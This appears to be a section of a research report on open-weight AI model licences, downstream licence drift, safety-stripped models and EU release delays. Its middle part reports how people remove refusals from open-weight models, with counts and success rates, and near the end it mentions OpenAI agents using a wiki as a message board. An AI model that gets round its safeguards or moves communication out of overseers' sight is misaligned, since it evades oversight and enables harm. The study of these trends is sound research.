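Meta has attached a use policy to every Llama generation since Llama 2, including Llama 4. The controversial parts of the licence have often been commercial, such as the requirement that a company with more than 700 million monthly users get a separate agreement with Meta. Llama shows that a large developer can keep a list of forbidden uses through several generations while loosening other terms, as Meta did with its rule about training on Llama's output.

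Meta's later flagship models are closed, which gives Meta more control over their users than it has with open-weight models. The change is therefore hardly an escape from safety terms, though one might count it as Meta leaving open-weight development.

OpenAI had no such licence to drop. After keeping its main models closed for years, it released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025. It had long restricted the use of its hosted models, and McDuff and colleagues noted in 2024 that it did not allow customers to generate content for election campaigns. Like Google, OpenAI releases weights under a permissive licence and sets rules for the models it hosts.

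### Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax

Chinese developers changed their licences repeatedly in 2026. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), compares the new clauses. Nearly all of them concern who must pay rather than safety.

Alibaba's first Qwen licence, in 2023, required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to apply for permission. Alibaba later moved many Qwen models to Apache 2.0 to win over developers. In 2026 it partly reversed this by requiring companies with more than $50 million in revenue to get a separate agreement if they use the flagship Qwen3.8-Max to sell model access or to offer a coding or office assistant. The licence gives Alibaba's own products as examples, so the requirement is fairly clearly meant to protect them from competition. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B remains under Apache 2.0.

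Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, has a similar rule for its K3 model. People can download, modify and sell it, but a company that sells access to models and has total revenue above $20 million over twelve months must negotiate with Moonshot. Because the threshold counts all of a company's revenue, it applies to a large cloud provider that has only just begun to offer K3. Reuters, as quoted by Huxiu, reported that Moonshot was asking for up to 30% of the resulting revenue.

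*China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs sees the same trend and calls it a shift to "paid weights". *免费的代价*, from another Chinese technology site, 钛媒体, describes open-source licences as becoming a tool for charging. So far, few users may have to pay. Huxiu notes that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well below any of the thresholds.

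MiniMax provides the clearest case of users objecting to a licence. In April 2026 it released its M2.7 model under a ban on all commercial use without written permission. Two months later, M3 allowed commercial use for products with up to $20 million in annual revenue, provided the developer notified MiniMax and displayed its name. One user thanked the company for listening to the feedback on M2.7. The complaint that MiniMax answered was about commercial use, and there is no sign in this episode of anyone demanding the freedom to do harm. (MiniMax's H3 video model has territorial exclusions too, which the company attributes to copyright lawsuits and unsettled regulation.)

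### GLM goes the other way

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, licensed its first GLM model only for non-commercial research. It then allowed commercial use by companies that registered, and moved to the MIT licence with GLM-4.5. The documentation for GLM-5.2, quoted by SemiAnalysis, advertises the licence as offering "no regional limits" and "technical access without borders".

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it withheld the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. According to Z.ai's figures, reported in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model scored 84.5 on a test of finding flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). It lagged behind at turning flaws into working attacks, although its score on one such test was 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

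Z.ai released the weights two weeks later, but not under the MIT licence. The licence it used instead adds one condition, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. A company that sells access to models, and whose group has more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review involves.

So a developer at the frontier, at least for finding flaws, has tightened its terms and given safety as a reason for delaying release. However, the new condition is a strange defence against hackers, because a company with $9 billion in revenue can offer the same model without a review, and a criminal with enough hardware can download it. The condition applies to the largest cloud companies, which are also the ones that Moonshot and Alibaba want to charge. Z.ai may think that these companies would spread the model furthest, or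 it may want a say in their business, and the text is consistent with both explanations.

The delay is better evidence of concern than the clause, because it set Z.ai back two weeks in a fast-moving market. But it was a limited step. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. In the same month, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the ordinary MIT licence.

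### Why the restrictions went

Competition for users explains much of the appeal of permissive licences. A permissive licence lets a model spread, and the developer can then charge customers who would rather not run it themselves. In August 2026, DeepSeek published new V4-Pro weights under the MIT licence on the same day that it announced higher prices for its own service, more than quadrupling the peak price of output. According to Huxiu, Z.ai raised its prices by 83% early in 2026 and its usage still grew by 400%. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes a more immediate reason for Moonshot to release weights. Moonshot had to stop accepting subscribers three days after launching K3 because it ran out of computing capacity, and other companies could run the model on theirs.

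Competition also explains why terms got stricter again. Once a flagship model is good enough that cloud companies need it, its maker can ask them for a share of their revenue and still attract developers with free smaller models.

But competition alone doesn't explain why developers would drop a ban on harassment, which few paying customers want to violate. The legal burden of the restrictions also matters. A start-up that adapts Gemma 3 for hospitals has to put Google's restrictions into its contracts, notify its own customers, and consider whether they cover any model it trains on Gemma's output. It has to do this even if nobody involved would misuse the model. By contrast, its lawyers already know what the Apache and MIT licences mean. Google listed "clarity" as one of three benefits, and DeepSeek also used the word "clear". The 2025 paper by McDuff and colleagues likewise describes developers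 struggling with the uncertainty of clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

Safety terms may have contributed to the developers' decisions to drop these licences. Neither DeepSeek's old licence nor the Gemma terms set a revenue threshold or banned commercial use. They differed from Apache or MIT mainly in listing forbidden uses and requiring that those restrictions be passed on. If the licences were a burden to businesses, the safety terms were a large part of it, even though the businesses may not have objected to what the terms prohibited.

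Some people object to any list of prohibited uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that exclude particular fields of use, and the tradition behind it includes the freedom to run a program for any purpose. A developer that wants to call its licence open source in this sense must drop the list, even a sensible one. Google emphasised that the Initiative had approved Apache 2.0.

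Regulation may also encourage developers to drop these restrictions. As Chae and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act generally exempts models under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties. A licence that forbids certain uses might not qualify, so a safety law would perversely reward developers for removing safety terms. However, the exemption does not cover models classed as a systemic risk under the Act, which include those trained with the most computing power. None of the developers here gave the exemption as a reason for dropping restrictions.

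Of the possible explanations, hostility to the safety terms themselves has the weakest evidence. Google and OpenAI still have rules against misuse on the services they run, where the rules actually constrain customers. A developer that disliked such rules would have dropped them there first.

### Did users leave Llama for Qwen because of the licence?

Many users have chosen model families with permissive licences over restrictive ones. In the January 2026 sample, Qwen accounted for 96 of the 500 most-downloaded models. All the models with custom licences that restrict use, including Llama, accounted for 89, and Gemma for another 17. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their dominance of open-weight downloads, while Chinese developers, especially Alibaba and DeepSeek, had gained share.

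One would expect this if users were leaving because of restrictive licences, but also if Qwen had better models, more sizes to choose from and more frequent releases. A small company choosing a base model will consider the licence along with the model's accuracy, its languages, whether it fits on the available hardware and how many other people can help when something breaks. Download counts don't separate these reasons. They also include automated and repeated downloads, so they don't measure how many people chose a model.

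Gemma is a good reason for doubt. By the day Google announced the change to Apache 2.0, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, all under the old terms. Restrictions may have kept some companies away, but they plainly did not stop the family from becoming popular. (Users may also have ignored them, which would make the restrictions cheap for users and useless for safety.)

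Chae and colleagues also found practically no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its documentation discusses safety. Their measure was based on keywords, not licence terms, and covered only models that were already popular. Still, the finding doesn't support the idea that users punish developers for paying attention to safety.

Testing how a licence affects downloads would require changing the licence and nothing else. Google could have moved Gemma 3 to Apache 2.0 and compared downloads before and after, but it left the older models under the old terms and introduced the new licence with better models. DeepSeek's V3 update also changed the model and the licence together. Even if downloads rose sharply after either release, we could not tell how much the licence contributed.

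### The case for keeping the restrictions

Supporters of behavioural-use licences argue that the restrictions lead to more open models, even if they prevent little harm and few users are ever sued. Without such a licence, a small team that is nervous about releasing a model and can't afford custom legal work may have to choose between releasing it with no restrictions and not releasing it at all. The four developers whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed in the 2024 study described this tension between openness and worry about misuse. All four had chosen such a licence, so the interviews don't cover developers who rejected one.

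A list of forbidden uses can also be useful outside court. A hosting site can cite it when removing a model, and users can report violations. Chae and colleagues argue that such policies can set shared standards of conduct even where legal action is impractical. PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, prefers models that are highly open but whose licences prohibit unethical uses.

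Some developers want such restrictions too. McDuff and colleagues put a free licence generator online in March 2024, with ten compulsory restrictions and fifteen optional ones. With little advertising, people used it to create 308 licences in fourteen months. The most popular optional clauses banned intentional deception, defamation or harassment, and breaking the law, although each appeared in only about a quarter of the licences. Only half of the users customised the list, so users showed more interest in having restrictions than in tailoring them.

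However, the generator's users are not very representative of the industry. Their projects included vision software for ships, medical analysis and earth observation, and they most often chose a licence that allowed only research use. A university group that wants to prevent misuse has different incentives from a company trying to persuade thousands of businesses to build on its model.

Developers can also return to use restrictions after dropping them. Stable Diffusion began with a behavioural-use licence, switched to an open-source one and then went back, according to the 2025 paper. Chae and colleagues propose to make such a return easier by rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models, with a use policy as part of the licence. If legal uncertainty drove developers away, a familiar standard text with the same prohibitions could bring some of them back. It would not satisfy developers who want the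 open-source label, because the prohibitions themselves disqualify a licence from having it.

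## Do a model's licence terms and safety training survive when others modify it?

A developer that keeps its restrictions still depends on others to pass them on. A derived model usually keeps the original model's licence, but applications built on a model almost never keep an AI-specific licence. Most of this loss looks like carelessness. Removing a model's refusals is deliberate, but the people who do it are mostly hobbyists and small teams, and many of the models they alter have permissive licences anyway.

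### How licences change down a lineage

Licence drift is a change in declared licence between a model and the models or applications built on it. Laufer and colleagues compared derived models on Hugging Face with the models they were directly built from, and found that 14.98% of 320,065 pairs had different licences.

The changes mostly ran in one direction. Laufer and colleagues arranged the twenty most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of the changes followed it. If people had switched licences at random, no ordering could have captured much more than half. Gemma's licence comes first, followed by two Llama licences and two RAIL licences. The later licences are mostly permissive licences and copyleft licences, which let people reuse a work if they share the result on the same terms. The licences for Llama 3.3 and BLOOM are exceptions that come after MIT.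 When people replace the Gemma licence, they most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though the Gemma terms require them to pass the restrictions on.

A rate of 15% can compound over many generations of models. If the same rate applied independently at every step and nobody ever changed a licence back, only 44% of fifth-generation models would still have the original licence.

However, the 15% doesn't measure lost safety terms, because it includes swaps between MIT and Apache 2.0, which make no difference to safety, and new licences that repeat the original's forbidden uses, as RAIL licences typically allow. A licence labelled "other" could therefore comply fully with the original's terms.

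### From models to applications

Two audits follow licences into the software that people build with the models. The first, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), searched GitHub, the main website for sharing software code, for applications that use popular models. It counted only applications whose code loaded a model, not those that just mentioned one in a comment, which left 136,375 applications using 6,999 models. AI-specific licences, such as RAIL, survived in only 0.4% of cases. Nearly all the other applications had permissive licences.

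The second audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced chains from training dataset to model to application. AI-specific licences survived the step from model to application in 4.2% of cases. For example, StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has an AI-specific licence that lists forbidden uses. Of the 321 applications that use StarCoder and have a recognisable licence, 314 dropped it.

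The second figure is ten times the first, but it would be a mistake to conclude that programmers became more careful. The audits sampled different models and counted differently:

- The 2026 audit covers only models whose makers list their training datasets, about 7% of the models on Hugging Face. Makers who document their data may attract users who are more careful about licences. The sample probably also omits many commercial models, because companies often keep their training data secret.
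- The 4.2% covers only chains with a recognisable licence at all three steps. A quarter of the chains with a licensed model ended in an application with no declared licence. Counting those as losses would lower the figure.
- The 2025 audit lists 513,561 licences for its 136,375 applications, so it seems to count an application several times if it contains several licences, even when one of them matches the model's. The 2026 audit counts a licence as surviving if it appears anywhere among the application's licences.

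None of these differences changes the main finding, since more than 95% of applications lose the AI-specific licence on either count.

### How much of this is deliberate?

A programmer who drops a ban on surveillance might be planning to build a surveillance tool, or might never have read the ban. The audits compare labels and don't record what the applications do, but the 2025 audit offers a clue about which explanation is more likely. For each type of licence, the table compares its share of all applications with how often applications keep it when the model has it.

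| Type of licence | Share of all application licences | Kept when the model has it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | 6.3% | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (a weaker form of copyleft) | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| AI-specific | 0.2% | 0.4% |

If programmers chose a licence without looking at the model's, about 91% of the applications built on permissively licensed models would still have a permissive licence, and about 0.2% of those built on models with AI-specific licences would have an AI-specific one. The actual figures are barely higher. So permissive licences appear to "survive" and AI-specific ones to "collapse" largely because most programmers choose a permissive licence whatever model they use.

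Programmers do seem to pay some attention to copyleft, which they keep about four times as often as this simple guess would predict. For many businesses copyleft is a heavier burden than a ban on harassment, because it can oblige them to publish their own code. If people dropped licences mainly to escape burdens, one would expect copyleft to do worse. Programmers have had decades to get used to it, though, and companies have software that checks for it. AI licences have neither advantage. (Some of the matches may be coincidences, since a programmer who likes copyleft may use it for every project.)

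Programmers neglect permissive licences too. MIT and Apache 2.0 require people only to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the licence text. Even among applications built on models with all the required documents, only 5.75% kept the notice. This is close to the 4.2% survival rate for AI-specific licences, although that figure comes from a study of licence types, not notices. Copying a text file takes almost no effort and doesn't restrict what anyone can do, so people who fail to do it are unlikely to be avoiding strict terms.

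Default settings probably contribute too. Laufer and colleagues found that the documentation of about 30% of derived models contains a phrase such as "automatically generated", and that a derived model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's. When software generates the documentation, the uploader may not have thought about the licence.

Compliance would also have been easy in most cases. The 2025 audit by Jewitt and colleagues included a prototype tool that suggests compatible licences, and it could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications without replacing the model. They suggest convenience, limited awareness and platform defaults as causes of non-compliance, but they did not ask any programmers about their reasons.

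Some of the drift must be deliberate. Laufer and colleagues take its direction as a sign that the pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of being sued. The 2026 audit suggests that developers who can't satisfy a restrictive licence may label their work permissive or drop the licence. Both explanations are plausible, but the direction of the drift is weak evidence for them, because careless people would also drift towards the most common licences. To find out how many people are evading the restrictions, researchers would have to ask developers, or check whether the applications do anything that the original licence forbids.

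It is also debatable how much is lost when an application drops the label. The audits found applications by searching their code for the names of models. Many of these applications contain no weights and download the model from Hugging Face when run. The original licence is still on the model's page there, and the application's licence may cover only the application's own code. Similarly, 81.5% of applications that use closed models over the internet also have permissive licences, which nobody would take as permission to break OpenAI's rules. But people who install the application may never visit the model's page, so they may not see the list of forbidden uses meant to restrain them.

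### The spread of safety-stripped models

People who modify a model may lose its licence by accident, but they remove its refusals deliberately. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report* that people can train or edit away the safeguards of open-weight models, and that the technical defences against this are still immature.

10a Labs counted 3,471 stripped models, not including copies. Users had compressed and repackaged these models 8,164 times, an average of 2.4 copies each, so that they would run on ordinary computers. Only 24% of those who strip models also repackage them. More than a thousand accounts strip models, but three accounts made 52% of the copies.

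Deleting an original therefore leaves its copies in place. Action against the biggest repackagers would affect more models, but it would not remove the copies they have already distributed. One of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but other people already had copies of the account's files.

Production of stripped models rose sharply after someone released a tool in late 2025 that automated the work. People published about 89 original stripped models a month before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers also rose, from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

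10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend stripped models. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. 10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. 10a Labs again used an AI classifier to sort the applications, and public code is a poor sample of private use, so we can't infer from the 25% what share of users have bad intentions.

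An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), had broadly similar results. It found 8,608 repositories of apparently stripped language models on Hugging Face by September 2025, from 1,303 accounts. That count includes repackaged copies, so it isn't comparable with the 3,471 from 10a Labs. A better comparison is the 12,360 repositories of all kinds that 10a Labs found about six months later. The two studies also used different search terms, and Sokhansanj's included "roleplay", which could catch models that nobody had stripped.

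Sokhansanj also tested whether the stripping worked by putting 50 prompts, most of them plainly harmful requests, to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. The modified models gave at least a partial answer 80.0% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. Size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters answered as often as models with 70 billion.

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

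Still, stripped models account for a small share of downloads. The repositories Sokhansanj studied had about 43 million recorded downloads in total, while a single ordinary Qwen model had 38 million. The harm isn't necessarily proportional to downloads, since a criminal needs only one. Bengio and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

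### Do stricter models attract more stripping?

The licences of Qwen, Llama and Gemma differ enough for a rough test of whether strict terms drive people to strip models of their safety training. If they do, people should strip the families with the strictest licences most. If popularity matters instead, people should strip each family roughly in proportion to how much they modify it for other purposes.

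The 10a Labs data imply that Qwen and Llama each account for about 30% of stripped repositories, and Gemma for about 10%. According to Hugging Face's 2026 report on open models, as quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen has 151,448 derivatives, 4.7 times as many as Llama, and Google's models have 82,506. Dividing stripped repositories by derivatives gives a rate for each family.

| Family | Restrictions on use | Stripped repositories | All derivatives | Stripped per 1,000 derivatives |
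|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Few for most models | about 3,750 | 151,448 | about 25 |
| Llama | Yes | about 3,650 | about 32,000 | about 115 |
| Gemma | Yes, until April 2026 | about 1,200 | 82,506 (all Google models) | about 15 |

These rates are very rough. The count of stripped models dates from before mid-March 2026 and the count of derivatives from several months later, when Qwen had grown further. Google's total also includes models other than Gemma, which makes Gemma's rate look lower than it is.

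Llama's high rate of stripping fits the idea that strict terms attract it, and also shows that popularity today doesn't explain everything. But Gemma's terms were about as restrictive as Llama's, and the rate for Qwen, whose terms are mostly permissive, fell between the two. The licence is therefore a poor predictor of how often people strip a model.

Timing probably explains part of Llama's rate. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, Llama's share of derivatives fell from 25% in November 2023 to 11% by February 2026, so many stripped Llama models date from a period when Llama was a much more common starting point. Classification errors may also contribute. Sokhansanj assigned models to families partly by their labels, and other companies' models sometimes have a "llama" label because they share Llama's design. If 10a Labs' classifier made the same mistake,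 it exaggerated Llama's share.

The changes over time favour popularity as the explanation. Chinese models rose from 1% of newly published stripped repositories in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since varied between 43% and 51%. Most of these Chinese models are Qwen models. *The ATOM Report* found that Qwen had become the most common base for derivatives of every kind as early as June 2024, and that its share was at least 40% from May 2025 to March 2026. The report also gives a figure of 69% for February 2026, apparently on a different measure. Sokhansanj found that Qwen's share of stripped models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards.

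Qwen's popularity has continued to grow. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's open models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. So people began stripping Qwen's safety training as the model became more widely used, although its permissive licence gave them no terms to escape. 10a Labs also concludes that people pick Qwen mainly because it is widely used.

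A model can also be strict by refusing more requests. This is a more natural motive for stripping than a strict licence, because stripping removes refusals but doesn't change the licence. People do complain that models refuse innocent requests, but there is little evidence that this makes them strip models. In Sokhansanj's test, the unmodified Qwen models answered fewer harmful prompts than the unmodified Llama model, whereas the rates above would suggest the reverse if refusals led to stripping. Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5% to 1.4% of stripped models. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, which would mean that thorough safety training discouraged stripping rather than provoking it.

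The best evidence that ease matters comes from the automated tool. In October 2025, nobody had published a model made with it. In November, it produced 132 of the new stripped models, more than half of that month's total, and the overall output of stripped models soon almost quadrupled. Stripping a model had become far easier, while no developer is known to have tightened its terms then. A sudden wave of stricter models could in principle have had the same effect, but only if it had arrived in the same month.

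Ease of use also explains which stripped models people build on. One family powers 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found, largely because a popular program for running models offers it by default. Application building sped up in mid-2025 as the models became easier to install, months before the automated tool existed.

The sizes of the modified models fit the same explanation. Models in the 10a Labs data cluster at 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Sokhansanj found a peak of about 1,750 models at roughly 8 billion. Removing safety training worked about as well on much larger models, so people probably prefer small ones because their hardware can run them. If they cared most about capability, they would mostly choose the largest models available, but few do.

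### Stable Diffusion 2.0

The clearest case of users rejecting a stricter model dates from November 2022, when Stability AI released version 2.0 of its open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company had filtered sexual images out of the training data much more aggressively than before. Many users complained that the new version was worse at drawing people, and kept using and adapting version 1.5. Within about two weeks, Stability AI released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a looser filter.

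Version 2.0 was stricter and users did stay away from it, but the reason is less certain. It also used a different component to interpret written prompts, which made it harder for users to imitate particular artists and celebrities. Some of those who stayed with 1.5 were objecting to this, or to worse pictures. The filter caused some of the problems with innocent images because it also removed harmless pictures of people, so users who wanted better portraits had the same reason not to upgrade as users who wanted pornography.

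Users could keep using the old version because they already had its weights. Stability AI could only try to make the new version more attractive, and it did so partly by relaxing the filter.

The case also suggests a trade-off in how developers make open-weight models safe. Refusals are fairly easy to remove, so people who dislike them can remove them from the newest model. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering the training data can prevent misuse more robustly, since a model can't easily reproduce what it never learned. But users who object to the filtering have to choose another model. One would therefore expect the more durable safeguard to drive more users away, at least when it also makes the model worse at legitimate tasks they want it for. Filtering out technical material about biological weapons should drive away far fewer users than filtering out nudity did, because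 hardly anyone needs that material.

Stability AI's users rejected version 2.0. The company, then a leading developer of image models, stayed and loosened its own safeguard.

### Who is defecting?

The people who drop AI-specific licences are mainly ordinary programmers, and most of them probably don't know they are breaking any terms. People who remove a model's safety training do so deliberately, but they aren't evading any licence terms if the base model has a permissive licence, as many Qwen models do.

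Sokhansanj concluded from account names that most providers of stripped models are individuals and small teams. The top 20 accounts are responsible for 86% of the recorded downloads. This makes them influential within the hobby, but they depend entirely on base models that larger companies have trained.

At least some of them object to safety restrictions on principle. The developer of the automated tool told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling climate. The developer is also planning to evade stricter rules before they arrive, by preparing to keep the tool available if hosting sites start removing stripped models. Milder limits would be unlikely to satisfy the developer, who objects to a few companies setting limits at all.

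A few companies are also involved. 10a Labs describes a commercial AI service that paid a well-known producer to make a stripped version of a model by Mistral, a French company. Other people then made 73 copies of it. The service sells access to many developers' models and is not a leading developer. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one stripped model among the 529 on a large marketplace for AI models, so there was little sign of a wider commercial market.

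DeepSeek is the closest to a leading developer in this evidence. One of the five supposedly unmodified models in Sokhansanj's test was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of R1. It answered 39% of the prompts, while none of the other four answered more than 18%. DeepSeek was trying to make a small model reason better, and nothing indicates that it meant to weaken the refusals, but the resulting model had weaker safeguards than the Qwen models in the same test.

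DeepSeek also made two models from Llama in the same way and released them under the MIT licence, with a note that the originals were under Meta's licences. This is licence drift by a leading developer, and a company with lawyers can't easily claim it didn't know the terms. But these were small side products built on another company's weights, unlike DeepSeek's flagship models.

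## Have developers kept models out of places with stricter rules?

Leading developers have released some models late in Europe and others not at all. Most of these delays appear to have come from privacy law rather than safety terms. Europeans have nearly always got the most capable model as soon as Americans did. The AI Act's safety duties have had little visible effect on releases so far, although enforcement is still new.

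### How GovAI compared releases

The main evidence is the GovAI study of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI looked for releases that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or not at all. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of all the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

Those shares come to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. The total is close to the 68 cases whose causes GovAI then investigated, so GovAI seems to have counted a release that was late in both places as two cases. It attributed 56 of the cases mainly to regulation and nine to other problems, such as a shortage of computing power, poor support for a language or an unfinished product. The other three fall into neither group.

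GovAI calls these judgements tentative, and regulation may not have been the only cause of any of the 56. The judgements also rely on public sources, which tend to repeat what companies say about themselves. A company that is short of chips might prefer to blame a regulator, in which case 56 is too high.

The study measures European delays against American launch dates, so it would also miss cases where a company postponed a launch or removed a feature everywhere to satisfy European law. Because all four companies are large and American, the study can't show whether leading developers withhold models more often than weaker ones do.

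### Did Europeans miss the best models?

Meta delayed or withheld the highest share of its releases among the four companies, about 26% in the EU and about 15% in the UK. Yet Meta was behind the leaders for at least part of this period. When it introduced its Muse Spark model in April 2026, its own figures placed the model fourth on one index, with 52 points against 57 for the leaders, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*.

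GovAI also checked for delays to the top models, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited once, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Europeans could not use it in Anthropic's web app until 71 days after Americans could, but European developers could build on it through the API from the first day. The wait ended in May 2024, before the AI Act entered into force.

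The top-ranked models do not appear to have been late more often than the average of 11%, as we would expect if strict rules drove away the best models first. But few models have held the top rank, and one delay among so few may amount to a rate close to 11%. The study is therefore no evidence that companies withheld their best models more often than others, and only weak evidence that they withheld them less often.

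Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that the companies had changed from research organisations into commercial ones, with experienced compliance staff and more reason to sell everywhere. Regulators had also made it clearer how privacy law applies to language models.

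By then the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for several months. So releases became more punctual while safety terms became stricter, the opposite of what one would expect if strict terms were driving developers out. Too much else was changing to conclude that the terms had no effect, but any effect was too small to stop the improvement.

### How privacy law delays a model

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using anyone's personal data, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own. People can also object to the use of their data. These rules are hard to apply to language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of text that includes personal details and can't easily remove one person's details from the trained weights.

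Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so they deal mainly with the Irish Data Protection Commission. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes two cases in which the Irish regulator intervened. In 2023 Google postponed its Bard chatbot in Europe after the regulator raised concerns. In May 2024 Meta sent more than two billion notifications telling Europeans that it would train AI on their public posts unless they filled in an objection form. The regulator said this would violate the GDPR, and Meta paused the plan.

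The dispute over training also delayed Meta's chatbot. 9to5Mac's *Meta AI chatbot rolling out to Europe after privacy delay* explains that regulators wanted users to opt in to training, while Meta wanted to let them opt out. The chatbot reached the EU about 18 months after its American launch, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, and Europeans still could not use it in Meta's smart glasses.

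Companies have blamed other laws for delays to other products. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delays to the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI's to the AI Act and Meta's to the GDPR. The table shows how long Europeans waited for four well-known products.

| Product | Law blamed | Wait after the American launch |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | GDPR | about 4 months |
| Meta AI chatbot | GDPR | about 18 months |
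| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Digital Markets Act | about 5 months |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | AI Act | about 1 month |

The European delay of OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode is the one most likely to have been caused by a safety term. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and it was unclear whether the ban would cover a model that can detect emotion in a speaker's voice. But OpenAI launched the feature in Europe before the ban took effect, so it can't have been very worried about it.

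Some European officials consider waits like these acceptable. Věra Jourová, the commissioner who led work on the GDPR, told CEPA that products might arrive "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else". Three of the four products in the table arrived within that time. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, and noyb, a privacy group, take a similar view, arguing that developers should make products that protect customers' safety and privacy.

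### Why the EU waited longer than the UK

The UK kept almost the same data protection law when it left the EU, but GovAI attributes the difference between 11% and 7% to how regulators applied that law. It says EU regulators enforced it more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. *AI at risk in the EU* also blames the way EU authorities interpret the GDPR, rather than the regulation itself, and says the British system resolves cases faster and more consistently. The AI Act is another possible explanation, because the UK has no equivalent.

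Individual cases often fit both explanations. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, in the UK and most of the world but not at first in the EU. MSPoweruser's *ChatGPT's Operator, its new AI agent, is yet to launch in Europe* attributed the delay to regulatory hurdles, which could mean any of the EU's laws. Overall, the timing favours GovAI's explanation, because delays were already becoming rarer when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

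However, timing also makes it unfair to compare the two laws by counting cases. The GDPR was in force for all 96 months of GovAI's data, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten. The Act therefore had far less time to delay releases, even if it were as big an obstacle. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that GovAI's researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers.

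### What changed in August 2026

The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models classed as a systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce the model's risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall it. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission would normally first hold a dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments. A company can be fined just for refusing to provide information, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

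The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover below €500 million, €15 million is more than 3%, so a small developer risks a larger fine relative to its size than a large one does. But the systemic-risk duties fall only on developers of the most capable models. If the Act ever pushes the strongest developers out, the cost and delay of those duties are a more likely reason than the fines.

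The Commission started using its powers quickly, and by the end of August it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, mostly companies not already in informal contact with it. In September a spokesperson raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases". So if a model disappears from Europe in future, the Commission may have ordered its removal rather than the developer choosing to withdraw it.

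The leading developers have mostly responded by engaging with the European Commission. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details about safety incidents, including how they had changed their practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

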